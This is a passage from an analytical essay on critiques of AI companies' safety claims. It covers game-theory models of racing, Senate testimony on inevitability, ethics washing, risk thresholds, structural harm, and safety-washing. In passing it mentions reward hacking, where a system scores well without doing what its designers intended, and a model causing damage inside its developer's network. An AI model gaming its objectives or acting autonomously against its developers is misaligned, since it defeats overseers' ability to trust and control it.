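At a 50% chance of catastrophe, A should do whatever B does. If B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −1 by building and 0 by holding back. Neither would want to break a mutual halt if each trusted the other to keep it. Suppose A thinks that B will build with probability *q*. Building gives A an average of −1 − 5*q*, and holding back gives it −10*q*, so A should build once *q* is above 1/5. That much suspicion is enough to start a race that neither developer wants. If A's executives then give speeches saying that AI is inevitable, B has more reason to build, and A's executives will believe that they were right.

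By the same arithmetic, A should build regardless of what B does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, copy B if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and notes that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the price of building an AI. If each developer lost 100 units in a catastrophe, the range in which A should copy B would run from about 8% to 90%. The worse the possible catastrophe, the wider the range of probabilities in which a race depends on each side expecting the other to build.

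Extra developers make restraint harder. If five rivals each had an independent 5% chance of building advanced AI, the chance that at least one would build it is 23%. And in 2026, AI companies can tell from their rivals' products whether those rivals are building it. On these payoffs, a single company that faces a 50% risk and an active rival does better by joining in. The alternative is for the companies to change course together, but that requires them to talk to each other, and speeches about inevitability discourage such coordination.

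These games leave out guardrails. Grace has a more elaborate model in which each developer divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is putting all its effort into speed. A developer that puts everything into safety gives up any chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also protects the rival's system. Putting everything into safety is still the better choice in the model, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. So even if "they will do it anyway" is true, it can be a reason to join the safety research rather than the race. Grace doesn't put much trust in the model, but she uses it to argue that the case for racing is far less obvious than people assume.

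### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

The claim that AI is inevitable was prominent in six US Senate hearings on AI oversight, held by a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from these hearings and grouped passages by theme. She found three ideas that industry witnesses repeated and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it advance the nation's values.

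Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and puts the number at ten out of sixteen. Elsewhere she says that 21 people testified, and her appendix lists them. Eight of the 21 (38%) are listed under the technology industry alone. Including the three who combine industry with academic or ethics work makes eleven (52%), and adding two with past ties to industry makes thirteen (62%). Industry was the largest group on any count, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. Affiliation is also only a rough guide to opinion. The appendix lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, and he had publicly called for a pause.

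Dally told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach points out that Senator Cory Booker used the same image: "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Booker said this at the first hearing, before Dally had testified, so he cannot have taken it from Dally. The image is a cliché, and the two men may have used it independently.

Her example from OpenAI's Sam Altman is more revealing because he never said that AI is inevitable. He contrasted gradual release with building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once", and left out the option of not building it.

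The clearest example is the response to a letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in 2023. Its signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop work at once, for half a year or longer, on training any model stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Two of that day's three witnesses, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter.

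The signatories had asked every laboratory to stop at once, so the objection that a company stopping alone would lose its place did not address their request. Blumenthal was making a political forecast, and he was one of the few people in the country with some power to prove it wrong. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability stopped Blumenthal from considering laws that would slow AI down. That may be so, but Blumenthal dismissed a pause, not regulation, and since he complained that the gold rush had too few law enforcers, he presumably wanted more of them.

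Leach did the thematic analysis alone and reports no check by a second coder, so another reader might have sorted the passages differently. She was looking for the hidden exercise of power, guided by theorists of that subject, which made her likely to notice it. She gives examples without counting them, so it is hard to know how often a senator or witness challenged the idea of inevitability. The transcripts cannot show where senators got their beliefs or whether those beliefs changed any legislation. Her study is good evidence that people used inevitability as an argument against a pause, but much weaker evidence that the industry gave senators the idea.

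### The choices behind the present course

Critics reply that AI development continues because of decisions people make, and that they could decide differently. In a 2025 chapter on the mythology of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, the AI Now Institute argued that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to the debate. The belief that if one company does not build AGI, another will gives governments an excuse to do nothing. But according to AI Now, both the Biden and Trump administrations used investment, executive authority and a deliberate lack of regulation to push American companies ahead.

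Government help on that scale suggests that the speed of AI development and the country that leads it depend on policy, though development might have continued without it. AI Now also relied on a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have advanced so much since then that this part of the chapter is outdated. The argument that policy choices shape AI development still holds, because someone who expects AGI soon can also recognise that governments are helping to pay for it.

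AI Now cites a precedent from the 1980s, when fear of Japanese dominance in AI helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative. The programme failed by its own standards. Today's AI works much better, so we can learn little about the technology from the comparison, but it does show that a government can spend heavily out of fear of a rival and misjudge the race.

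James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes how such a prediction could make itself come true. Investors put in money because AGI seems near. Researchers follow the money, other approaches to AI get less support, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. AGI then comes nearer. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability", and it resembles Grace's game at a 50% risk, in which each player builds because it expects the other to. However, O'Sullivan does not measure the effect, and investors have other motives, since a company with millions of paying customers can raise money even if AGI does not seem near.

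Inevitability can also be a matter of degree. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Leach quotes, wrote in 1980 that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology. After that, their choices become "strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". If Winner is right, this entrenchment makes the inevitability claim truer each year that people act on it. For example, a pause in 2023 would have idled far less equipment than a pause in 2026.

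### Technologies that people have held back

Grace argues that people often hold back from developing technologies. Scientists in many countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though no explicit agreement between those countries stops them, and China imprisoned a man who edited babies' genes. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, declared a moratorium on their own work and then adopted guidelines that banned certain experiments. Nuclear power and genetically modified food have spread much more slowly than they could have. Valuable inventions can also go undeveloped without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

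None of these cases is very close to AI. A country that modified its citizens' genes would wait decades for any advantage, whereas an AI company can earn money from a new model within weeks. The DNA moratorium involved a small scientific field with little money at stake, and it ended in rules about how to do the work, which AI companies also offer. Coal and gas were ready substitutes for nuclear power.

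Grace also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped arrange for nuclear scientists to withhold results that might have helped Germany in the 1940s. This was restraint in publishing, and it served the side racing to build the bomb.

Restraint was not always wise, either. One of Grace's examples is a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. It is evidence that a regulator can hold back a valuable technology for a generation, and that the delay can do serious harm.

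The cases refute the claim that people always develop a valuable technology as fast as they can. Most of them are delays, which is enough for Grace's argument. She complains that people treat a pause that cannot last forever as if it would not last at all. Somebody may be bound to build advanced AI eventually, but that could mean 2028 or 2050, and Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

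### China and verification

Defenders of continued development make a better argument than fatalism when they say that restraint has to be mutual and that nobody knows how to make it so. John Strand, who owns a security company, made a version of this argument in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* in September 2026. He said that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same. Until the United States, China and the main AI companies join the same talks, he expects any country or company that adopts limits alone to have great difficulty keeping them. He had been inclined to think that calls for a slowdown were a performance, but decided that it hardly mattered whether they were.

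China's reaction that month to Amodei's essay calling for pacing seemed to bear him out. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". ABC News also reported that Trump refused to slow down, so both governments had rejected at least parts of the essay within two days of its publication.

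But Amodei wanted China to cooperate on slowing AI while the United States kept restricting Chinese access to advanced chips to preserve the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Beijing would naturally wonder what such cooperation was supposed to look like. China's answer shows that it will not readily agree to slow down while it is behind. Nobody has found out how it would respond to an offer of equal limits.

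Anthropic defends the combination in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies would strengthen their efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* predicts the opposite, based on what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One country arms itself for defence, its neighbour takes this for aggression and arms too, and both end up less safe. In Grace's terms, each country's preparations raise its rival's estimate of *q*.

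Events since September give some support to each side. Twelve days after the foreign ministry's rebuke, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne reported that Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The new chip restrictions came out in the same week. Rivals can evidently cooperate while they compete, but everything the two governments have announced concerns testing AI, using it and responding when it goes wrong, and none of it limits how powerful a system either country may build.

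Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who discuss a full pause in AI development mean one that both the United States and China would join. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China would also sign. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement in which the two countries would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while leaving current safe applications available. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. The objection that China would carry on therefore holds against a mutual pause only if inspectors could not catch it doing so, and whether they could is an open question. Inspectors can count large data centres, but they would find it much harder to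 detect a research team that had discovered how to get more from the same chips.

A country that slowed down alone might also lose less of its lead than proponents of the race argument assume. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories use distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, to stay "right on our heels". Chhabra presented this as freeloading on American investment, but it also means that American progress speeds up Chinese progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concludes that slowing American development would slow China's too. The effect must have a limit, since a country that relies on copying will start to do more of its own research as it catches up.

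### Would there have been less AI?

If the inevitability claim were entirely true, the charge that safety assurances have led to more AI development would be false, because the same development would have happened without them.

One company's withdrawal would make no difference only if rivals replaced all the work it gave up. If a company doing a quarter of the world's frontier research stopped, and its rivals took up 80% of that work, the total would still fall by 5%. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the others, so the total could fall further. A company that quits alone probably would not prevent advanced AI, but it could well delay it.

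Critics, however, are mostly concerned with the effect of safety assurances from the whole industry, not with what would happen if one company quit. They think these assurances have calmed the public and legislators, and that without them the most likely result would have been a law binding every company in the country. Because such a law would also bind domestic rivals, the fear of losing out to them is no objection to it. The fear of losing out to China is an objection, but a weaker one than it sounds if Chinese companies depend partly on American progress.

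The critics' claim is therefore possible but unproven. Nobody has found a country at the frontier of AI development whose companies offered no assurances, so the United States can't be compared with one. Even without assurances, the Senate might have rejected a pause because it was enthusiastic about the benefits or feared China. Development would more plausibly have slowed than stopped, and even that would have depended on legislators using their freedom to act.

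Weaker versions of the inevitability claim give defenders little help. Leach finds it contradictory that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable and also warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. The two statements are consistent if the witnesses meant that somebody will build advanced AI somewhere, but not necessarily in America. But then American companies still need permission to build it in America now, and that permission is not inevitable.

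## The critique from researchers of corporate power and present harms

American companies need permission to keep building frontier AI, and some critics think they get it partly by talking about ethics and safety. These critics study discrimination, surveillance, warfare and the power of large technology companies. They worry more about what AI systems and their makers do now than about a future catastrophe. Their argument began around 2018, several years before ChatGPT, as a complaint about corporate ethics.

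### Ethics washing

Technology companies were then publishing ethical principles and setting up ethics boards, and critics called this ethics washing, a way to ward off binding rules. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, wrote that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation". He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for a scandal at DeepMind over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Unlike data protection law, a company's values give patients no grounds to go to court when they are breached.

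Wagner accepted that ethics could improve technology. He proposed six minimum requirements for a serious ethical commitment:

- The organisation involves everyone with a stake in the technology, early and regularly.
- Somebody independent oversees it.
- It explains how and why it reaches its decisions.
- It keeps to a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those over others.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights.
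- It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict.

These requirements suit safety promises equally well. A safety framework that a company can rewrite whenever it likes would struggle with the fourth.

*The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) is an insider's account by Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame describes three ways to regulate a technology. Governments can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban the technology. The industry tends to support the first two and oppose the last. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Such a test can show whether the software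 recognises black faces as reliably as white ones, but it does not address the value challenge from campaigners who think the police should not have the software at all.

The article's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not adopt these tools. One colleague complained in an email that the draft would "validate" the tools by presenting their faults as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that the presence of universities and civil liberties groups in the Partnership "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", since they had no power in it. Joichi Ito, the Media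 Lab's director, told an investor that the Partnership's staff "water down stuff we try to say".

These emails are good evidence that the Partnership turned an objection to a technology into a list of conditions for using it. They are weaker evidence of a commercial plot, since, as Ochigame notes, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such tools. Ito also thought that DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, who helped set up the Partnership, had meant it to be more substantive and that it had drifted. The article's broadest claim is that most well-funded work on ethical AI fits the industry's agenda, which Ochigame supports with many examples but no count.

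The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar complaint about the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines, which he and 51 other experts spent nine months writing. In slides from March 2019, he called them "strongly industry-dominated". Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the group's 52 members represented companies or lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automated facial identification. Industry members pushed to remove the term "red lines", and the final text contains neither that term nor the word "non-negotiable".

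Metzinger defined ethics washing as an attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, as Times Higher Education reported. The group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines in time, which may have postponed regulation. But the Commission still proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021, and the final law bans social scoring, which was on Metzinger's list. In an op-ed that appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world.

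One deletion followed pressure from academics rather than industry. The group dropped a section on long-term risks, such as highly intelligent systems becoming independent, after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave over it. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) says he helped Metzinger with text that was cut, and agrees with him about ethical "white-washing", so people who worry about catastrophe have made this charge too.

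Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies misused ethics but thought some of their critics had begun to dismiss ethics altogether. These critics treated moral philosophy as a public relations exercise, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower theorising about practical problems. Bietti saw ethics as a method of inquiry for comparing policies, including self-regulation. Her reply is good because the charge of ethics washing is itself a moral claim. Someone who says that a company ought not to dodge regulation needs reasons, and working them out requires ethics.

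Green (2021) wrote that the real dispute was over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it. Harcourt (2026) added in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that people can criticise AI to avoid facing their own responsibility for the values it embodies.

### From ethics to safety

Companies now talk far more about safety than about ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, the peak year for all three terms, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

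Wilfley and colleagues conclude that safety talk has crowded out questions of justice, which they call ethics washing. Their counts are solid, but the label is odd because earlier critics accused companies of using the word "ethics" too freely, and OpenAI hardly uses it. Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because in machine learning a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues caught that by looking at the surrounding phrases. A count of the word "ethics" could also miss an article that discusses fairness at length without using it.

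### How companies write about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each, checking them for relevance. About half the documents were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces.

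The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some arrangements of power seem normal. They first labelled what each passage was about, such as the developer's responsibility or the limits of enforcement, and then how the company made its point, for example with a metaphor. They then compared the labels across all the documents, and considered what the companies had left out and what else they might have meant. Two of the researchers developed the labels together on samples, and one of them then labelled the whole collection.

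De and colleagues found that the companies accept some responsibility themselves, through testing and safety teams, and assign the rest to governments, civil society and users. Google, for example, warns that users may place more faith in an AI system's correctness "than is warranted".

Accountability was much less clear. De and colleagues use the term to mean an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened, whereas responsibility concerns taking care in future. Google says it will "help shape responsible governance, accountability, and regulation", but does not say who would face consequences when a system hurts someone. It recommends caution on legal liability because the wrong rules might "place unfair blame" or "stifle innovation".

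The companies also describe safety as an ongoing experiment. OpenAI writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases systems gradually and improves them as people use them. De and colleagues argue that this framing gives companies leeway to fail. A company that has said it cannot foresee every harm can treat each harm that occurs as a lesson.

OpenAI's charter uses safety to justify developing advanced AI. It states that to deal with the effects of AGI on society, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic compares the testing of AI to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft, both of which come from industries where a regulator can order a shutdown.

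Anyone can check these quotations, and they are good evidence that the companies say more about taking care than about who pays for harm. Seeing a strategy in them takes interpretation. OpenAI's remark about laboratories is true, and doctors likewise watch for side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Google also wrote that leaving certain decisions to companies would be "undemocratic", which looks like a concession. De and colleagues think Google reinforced its authority over everything else by treating those decisions as exceptional. But if a company gains authority whether it resists or accepts outside control, it is hard to see what it could write that would count against the theory.

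The collection ends in July 2025, so it leaves out the 2026 essays in which Amodei asked for stricter outside control of his company.

An analysis of texts also cannot show how readers responded to them, and Leach's study of Senate hearings has the same limit. De and colleagues write that the companies' language strategies "consolidate legitimacy", but legitimacy is a belief, and they did not study anybody's beliefs. Few people may have read these pages, and some who did may have become more suspicious. De and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest surveys, controlled experiments and sitting with users as they read.

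### Risk thresholds and "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, make a more technical argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its foundation, a risk threshold. A risk threshold is the level of expected harm above which people judge a system unacceptable.

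Their model is nuclear power. During the Cold War, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, formalised the first methods of analysing nuclear risk. Under his approach, experts estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Elected representatives and regulators then decide how much of that risk the public will tolerate, and engineers must show that the system stays within the limit. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ended with the estimates. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equal to the risks of ordinary life, and a design target far below that.

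That limit concerns individual risk, the chance that a given person will die in a year. Societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once, and it can be unacceptable even when individual risk is low. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. That averages one death a year. In a country of 300 million people, it adds one in 300 million to each person's annual risk of death, which is 30,000 times smaller than Starr's limit. Many people would still refuse a one in a thousand chance of such a disaster. Khlaaf and Myers West write that democracies weigh both kinds of risk. Somebody has to decide how to balance them before an engineer can say that a system is safe enough.

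Once a threshold exists, engineers can design to it. Safety integrity levels, for example, grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at the lowest level may fail up to once in ten times, and one at the highest level no more than once in 10,000. Governments have not agreed on comparable figures for AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have engaged in "safety revisionism", replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. In engineering, "safety" means preventing a system from harming its surroundings in a particular use, but in AI it often means that a model follows human intentions or that dangerous capabilities do not spread. A safety case should show that a system meets a threshold already set, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the threshold. Red-teaming in AI usually means probing a model for harmful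 outputs, whereas a cybersecurity red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond.

The evidence for these changes of meaning is in the developers' own documents, and most of it is convincing. But Khlaaf and Myers West are too sweeping when they include Clymer and colleagues among those who leave words like "catastrophe" unspecified, since Clymer and colleagues suggest both a rough definition and a 0.1% limit. Khlaaf and Myers West's deeper complaint still holds, because the researchers chose that definition and limit themselves.

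The last step of the argument is that loose terminology makes it easier for militaries to adopt AI. Defence officials work with standards in which "safety case" has a strict meaning. If a supplier uses the term for something weaker, officials may approve a system that does not meet those standards. Fear of losing a race with China gives them a reason to hurry.

Khlaaf and Myers West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Department of Defense set up to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose models. They say the task force concentrated on models' general capabilities and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. A model's score on general puzzles is poor evidence that it can help choose targets. They also describe the Israeli army's use of AI models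 to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. Errors in transcription or translation can affect decisions about whom to attack.

These cases are evidence that armed forces have adopted AI without adequate testing, but they do not show that the vocabulary of AI safety was the cause. Khlaaf and Myers West name no official who approved a system because its supplier had a safety case. They quote JD Vance, the US vice-president, who said in 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and they blame AI developers for giving the word a meaning that made it easy to dismiss. But the quotation suggests a simpler explanation, because a government that dismisses safety does not need a misleading safety case before it buys AI for its army.

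Developers can reply that the older methods do not fit general-purpose models. A safety engineer starts from a specified use, and a model like Claude or Gemini has thousands. Khlaaf and Myers West agree that there is no standard way to assess "general" safety, and conclude that evaluators should examine specific uses. That is a good rule for a targeting system, whose buyer knows what it is for, but it helps less with a public chatbot that someone might use to plan an attack, or with a model that does damage inside its developer's network before anyone has chosen a use for it. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat models' capacity to cause harm autonomously as speculative, a view that has been harder to maintain since the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

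Developers therefore have good reason to test for dangerous capabilities as well as for failures in particular uses. But better tests would not give them the right to decide how much danger is acceptable. DeepMind appears to agree, since it has said that society should decide which harms count as severe.

### Structural harm under "safe AI"

A system can also harm people without any accident. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagines a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with her sex or race. The software has no obvious bug and nobody has hacked it, but it has still harmed her. She may be unable to complain, because the burden of proof is on her and the decision comes without reasons. If "safe" means only that nothing visibly goes wrong, the company can call this system safe.

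Deepak P. calls this structural harm. Other examples are racist policing software, discriminatory insurance pricing and programs that keep gig workers' pay low to raise a platform's profits. Some of these systems do just what their owners want. Companies could expose such harm by disclosing a system's code and training data, its built-in objectives, or the reasons for each decision. Deepak P. writes that the safety debate of 2023 hardly addressed any of these disclosures. A US executive order that year, for example, required developers to share safety results with the government, but did not require them to inform the public. A reputation for safety could then give harmful systems a "veneer" and make them seem normal.

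The job example shows that a system can be unjust and still count as safe in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show that governments and companies use that sense. As evidence that they do, Deepak P. fairly points out that official safety plans mentioned rights and concentrated power but offered few practical measures to deal with them. A second piece of evidence, a European Parliament press release about a bill "to ensure AI in Europe is safe", is weak because the same sentence promised respect for fundamental rights and democracy. Fearnley and Habli also found that the meaning of "safety" had widened to include biased hiring software.

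In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a still wider definition, under which AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The rejected applicant's case would then count as a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this definition simple and appealing, but say it conflicts with some of the ways people in the field think and talk. A company could use the wide definition in a policy paper but the narrow one in its tests.

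A common reply to this critique is that present and future harms can share remedies. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might help researchers catch a model deceiving its developers and help a court find out why a model rejected a job applicant. Independent audits could serve both purposes too. But the people harmed must be able to use the remedy, and the applicant is no better off if only the developer's staff can look inside the model.

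The two groups of researchers also seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found only fragile links between AI safety and AI ethics. It recommends shared research programmes and venues.

### How AI safety gained authority as a field

If safety has become the usual way to discuss AI's harms, that is partly because people set out to build a field around it. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies the field's epistemic culture, the shared practices by which its members produce knowledge and decide what to believe. It traces this culture to three ideas: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster; and AI safety itself. These ideas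 spread through careers advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

Each of these could add to the field's authority. A prize, for instance, encourages newcomers to work on problems its organisers have chosen. Papers can turn a philosophical worry into a technical subject. *Mind the Gap!* gives the example of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took up fears that philosophers such as Nick Bostrom had raised and set out five research problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

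Ahmed and colleagues warn of an epistemic monoculture, in which a close-knit community favours certain risks and methods and neglects others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study and argues that researchers should have to publish their materials and disclose red-teaming results so that outsiders can challenge their claims. It reasons that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has great influence on policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

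Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* claims that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues' observations are good evidence of how the community recruits people and spreads its ideas, but showing that the culture drives policy would require tracing particular decisions to it.

How a belief spread also does not show whether it is true. Critics of AI safety have received industry money too. According to Ochigame, Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored a prominent conference on fairness in computing, and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind paid part of the AI Now Institute's costs in its early years. This funding does not make Khlaaf and Myers West wrong about risk thresholds. Likewise, the fear of an AI catastrophe could be justified even if a small, well-funded community spread it. Some of the people who hold that fear are among the AI companies'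 harshest critics.

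## The critique from people who fear AI catastrophe

For years, many people who think AI could kill everyone welcomed Anthropic, a company that says the same. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic drew most of its early employees from the AI safety community and counted that community among its closest allies. By November 2026, when the company first sold shares to the public, some prominent members of the community had come to see it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

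These critics believe the companies' warnings but dispute that understanding the danger makes a company fit to take the risk.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

These critics call the problem safety-washing, which means making an organisation or product look safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the web forum LessWrong, proposed the term to people working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The post modelled the term on greenwashing and used the oil company Chevron as an example. Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California, and reportedly spends little on its upkeep but many millions on television advertisements about it. According to the post itself, these figures come from a book hostile to Chevron and could mislead, though the preserve and the advertisements exist.

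Its other example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. The post's guess is that such signs do a little good for the environment and that some of the people who put them up care about it, but that hotels would care less if water and power were cheaper. Safety-washing can therefore be sincere and do some good, so a company cannot refute the charge by showing that its safety work helps, and a critic has to show that the work looks better than it is.

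That can be hard to show. The post's AI example was a start-up that was training models to operate every API, the type of interface through which programs use one another, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The post concluded that the project probably did more harm than good, based on the company's website and not on conversations with anyone who worked there.

The word may be older than the post. One commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, when accusations of ethics washing were also spreading. If the commenter is right, the people who fear catastrophe borrowed the word, knowingly or not, from critics of corporate power.

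In January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob, writing in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, turned the idea into a list of tactics. A company that wants to look safe might:

- choose whichever approach to safety suits it and concentrate on that;
- say "safety" when it means other things the public wants, such as a model that is not hateful or biased;
- set up a safety team and show it to journalists, but give it little power;
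- encourage the view that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The last of these is an odd fit, since a company that mocks the worry cannot also profit from soothing it. The second has become so common that Fearnley and Habli documented it across the field.

Vaintrob also listed four harms: people become confused about what matters; some do damage by accident when they work for or give money to companies they have misunderstood; a false sense of security leads others to prepare less; and companies that already get credit for looking safe have less reason to pay for actual safety. She proposed more specific language, such as "existential safety" for the prevention of human extinction, and outside certification similar to farm animal welfare labels. She warned that companies could game the standards too.

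### How reassurance could make a catastrophe more likely

Later critics have built on these harms, and their argument has roughly four parts.

The simplest version of this critique is that safety branding placates people who would otherwise object. For example, a senator's aide who is worried about AI might have a few hours a week for the subject. If she reads that a leading company has hundreds of people working on safety, she may spend those hours on something else. Vaintrob cited a marketing firm's survey in which more than half of consumers said that claims about animal welfare and "natural" farming made them more likely to buy meat and eggs. What shoppers say may not match what they do, and food is very different from superintelligence, but the survey suggests that a reassuring label can influence people who never check it.

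Safety branding also attracts talent and money. An engineer who fears AI might never join an ordinary technology company but might join one whose stated purpose is to make AI safe. Critics within effective altruism have complained for years that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity linked to the movement, advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some engineering jobs that had little to do with safety, as ways to help with the world's most pressing problems. Early investors in Anthropic included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both known for funding work on AI risk. Defenders of those investments answer that founders of such standing would have found venture capital anyway. That is probably true, but researchers who joined only because of the mission would have been harder to replace.

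A third worry is that genuine safety work becomes harder to recognise. Suppose a foundation receives ten proposals labelled "safety", and five of them would mainly make models more useful. If it can't tell which five, it wastes half its money, and the other applicants gain nothing from being honest. Learning the signs of safety-washing won't solve this permanently because, as one reader of the LessWrong post pointed out, adversaries and wishful thinkers both adapt to what others expect of them. For example, once funders start to look for a published safety framework, everyone will publish one.

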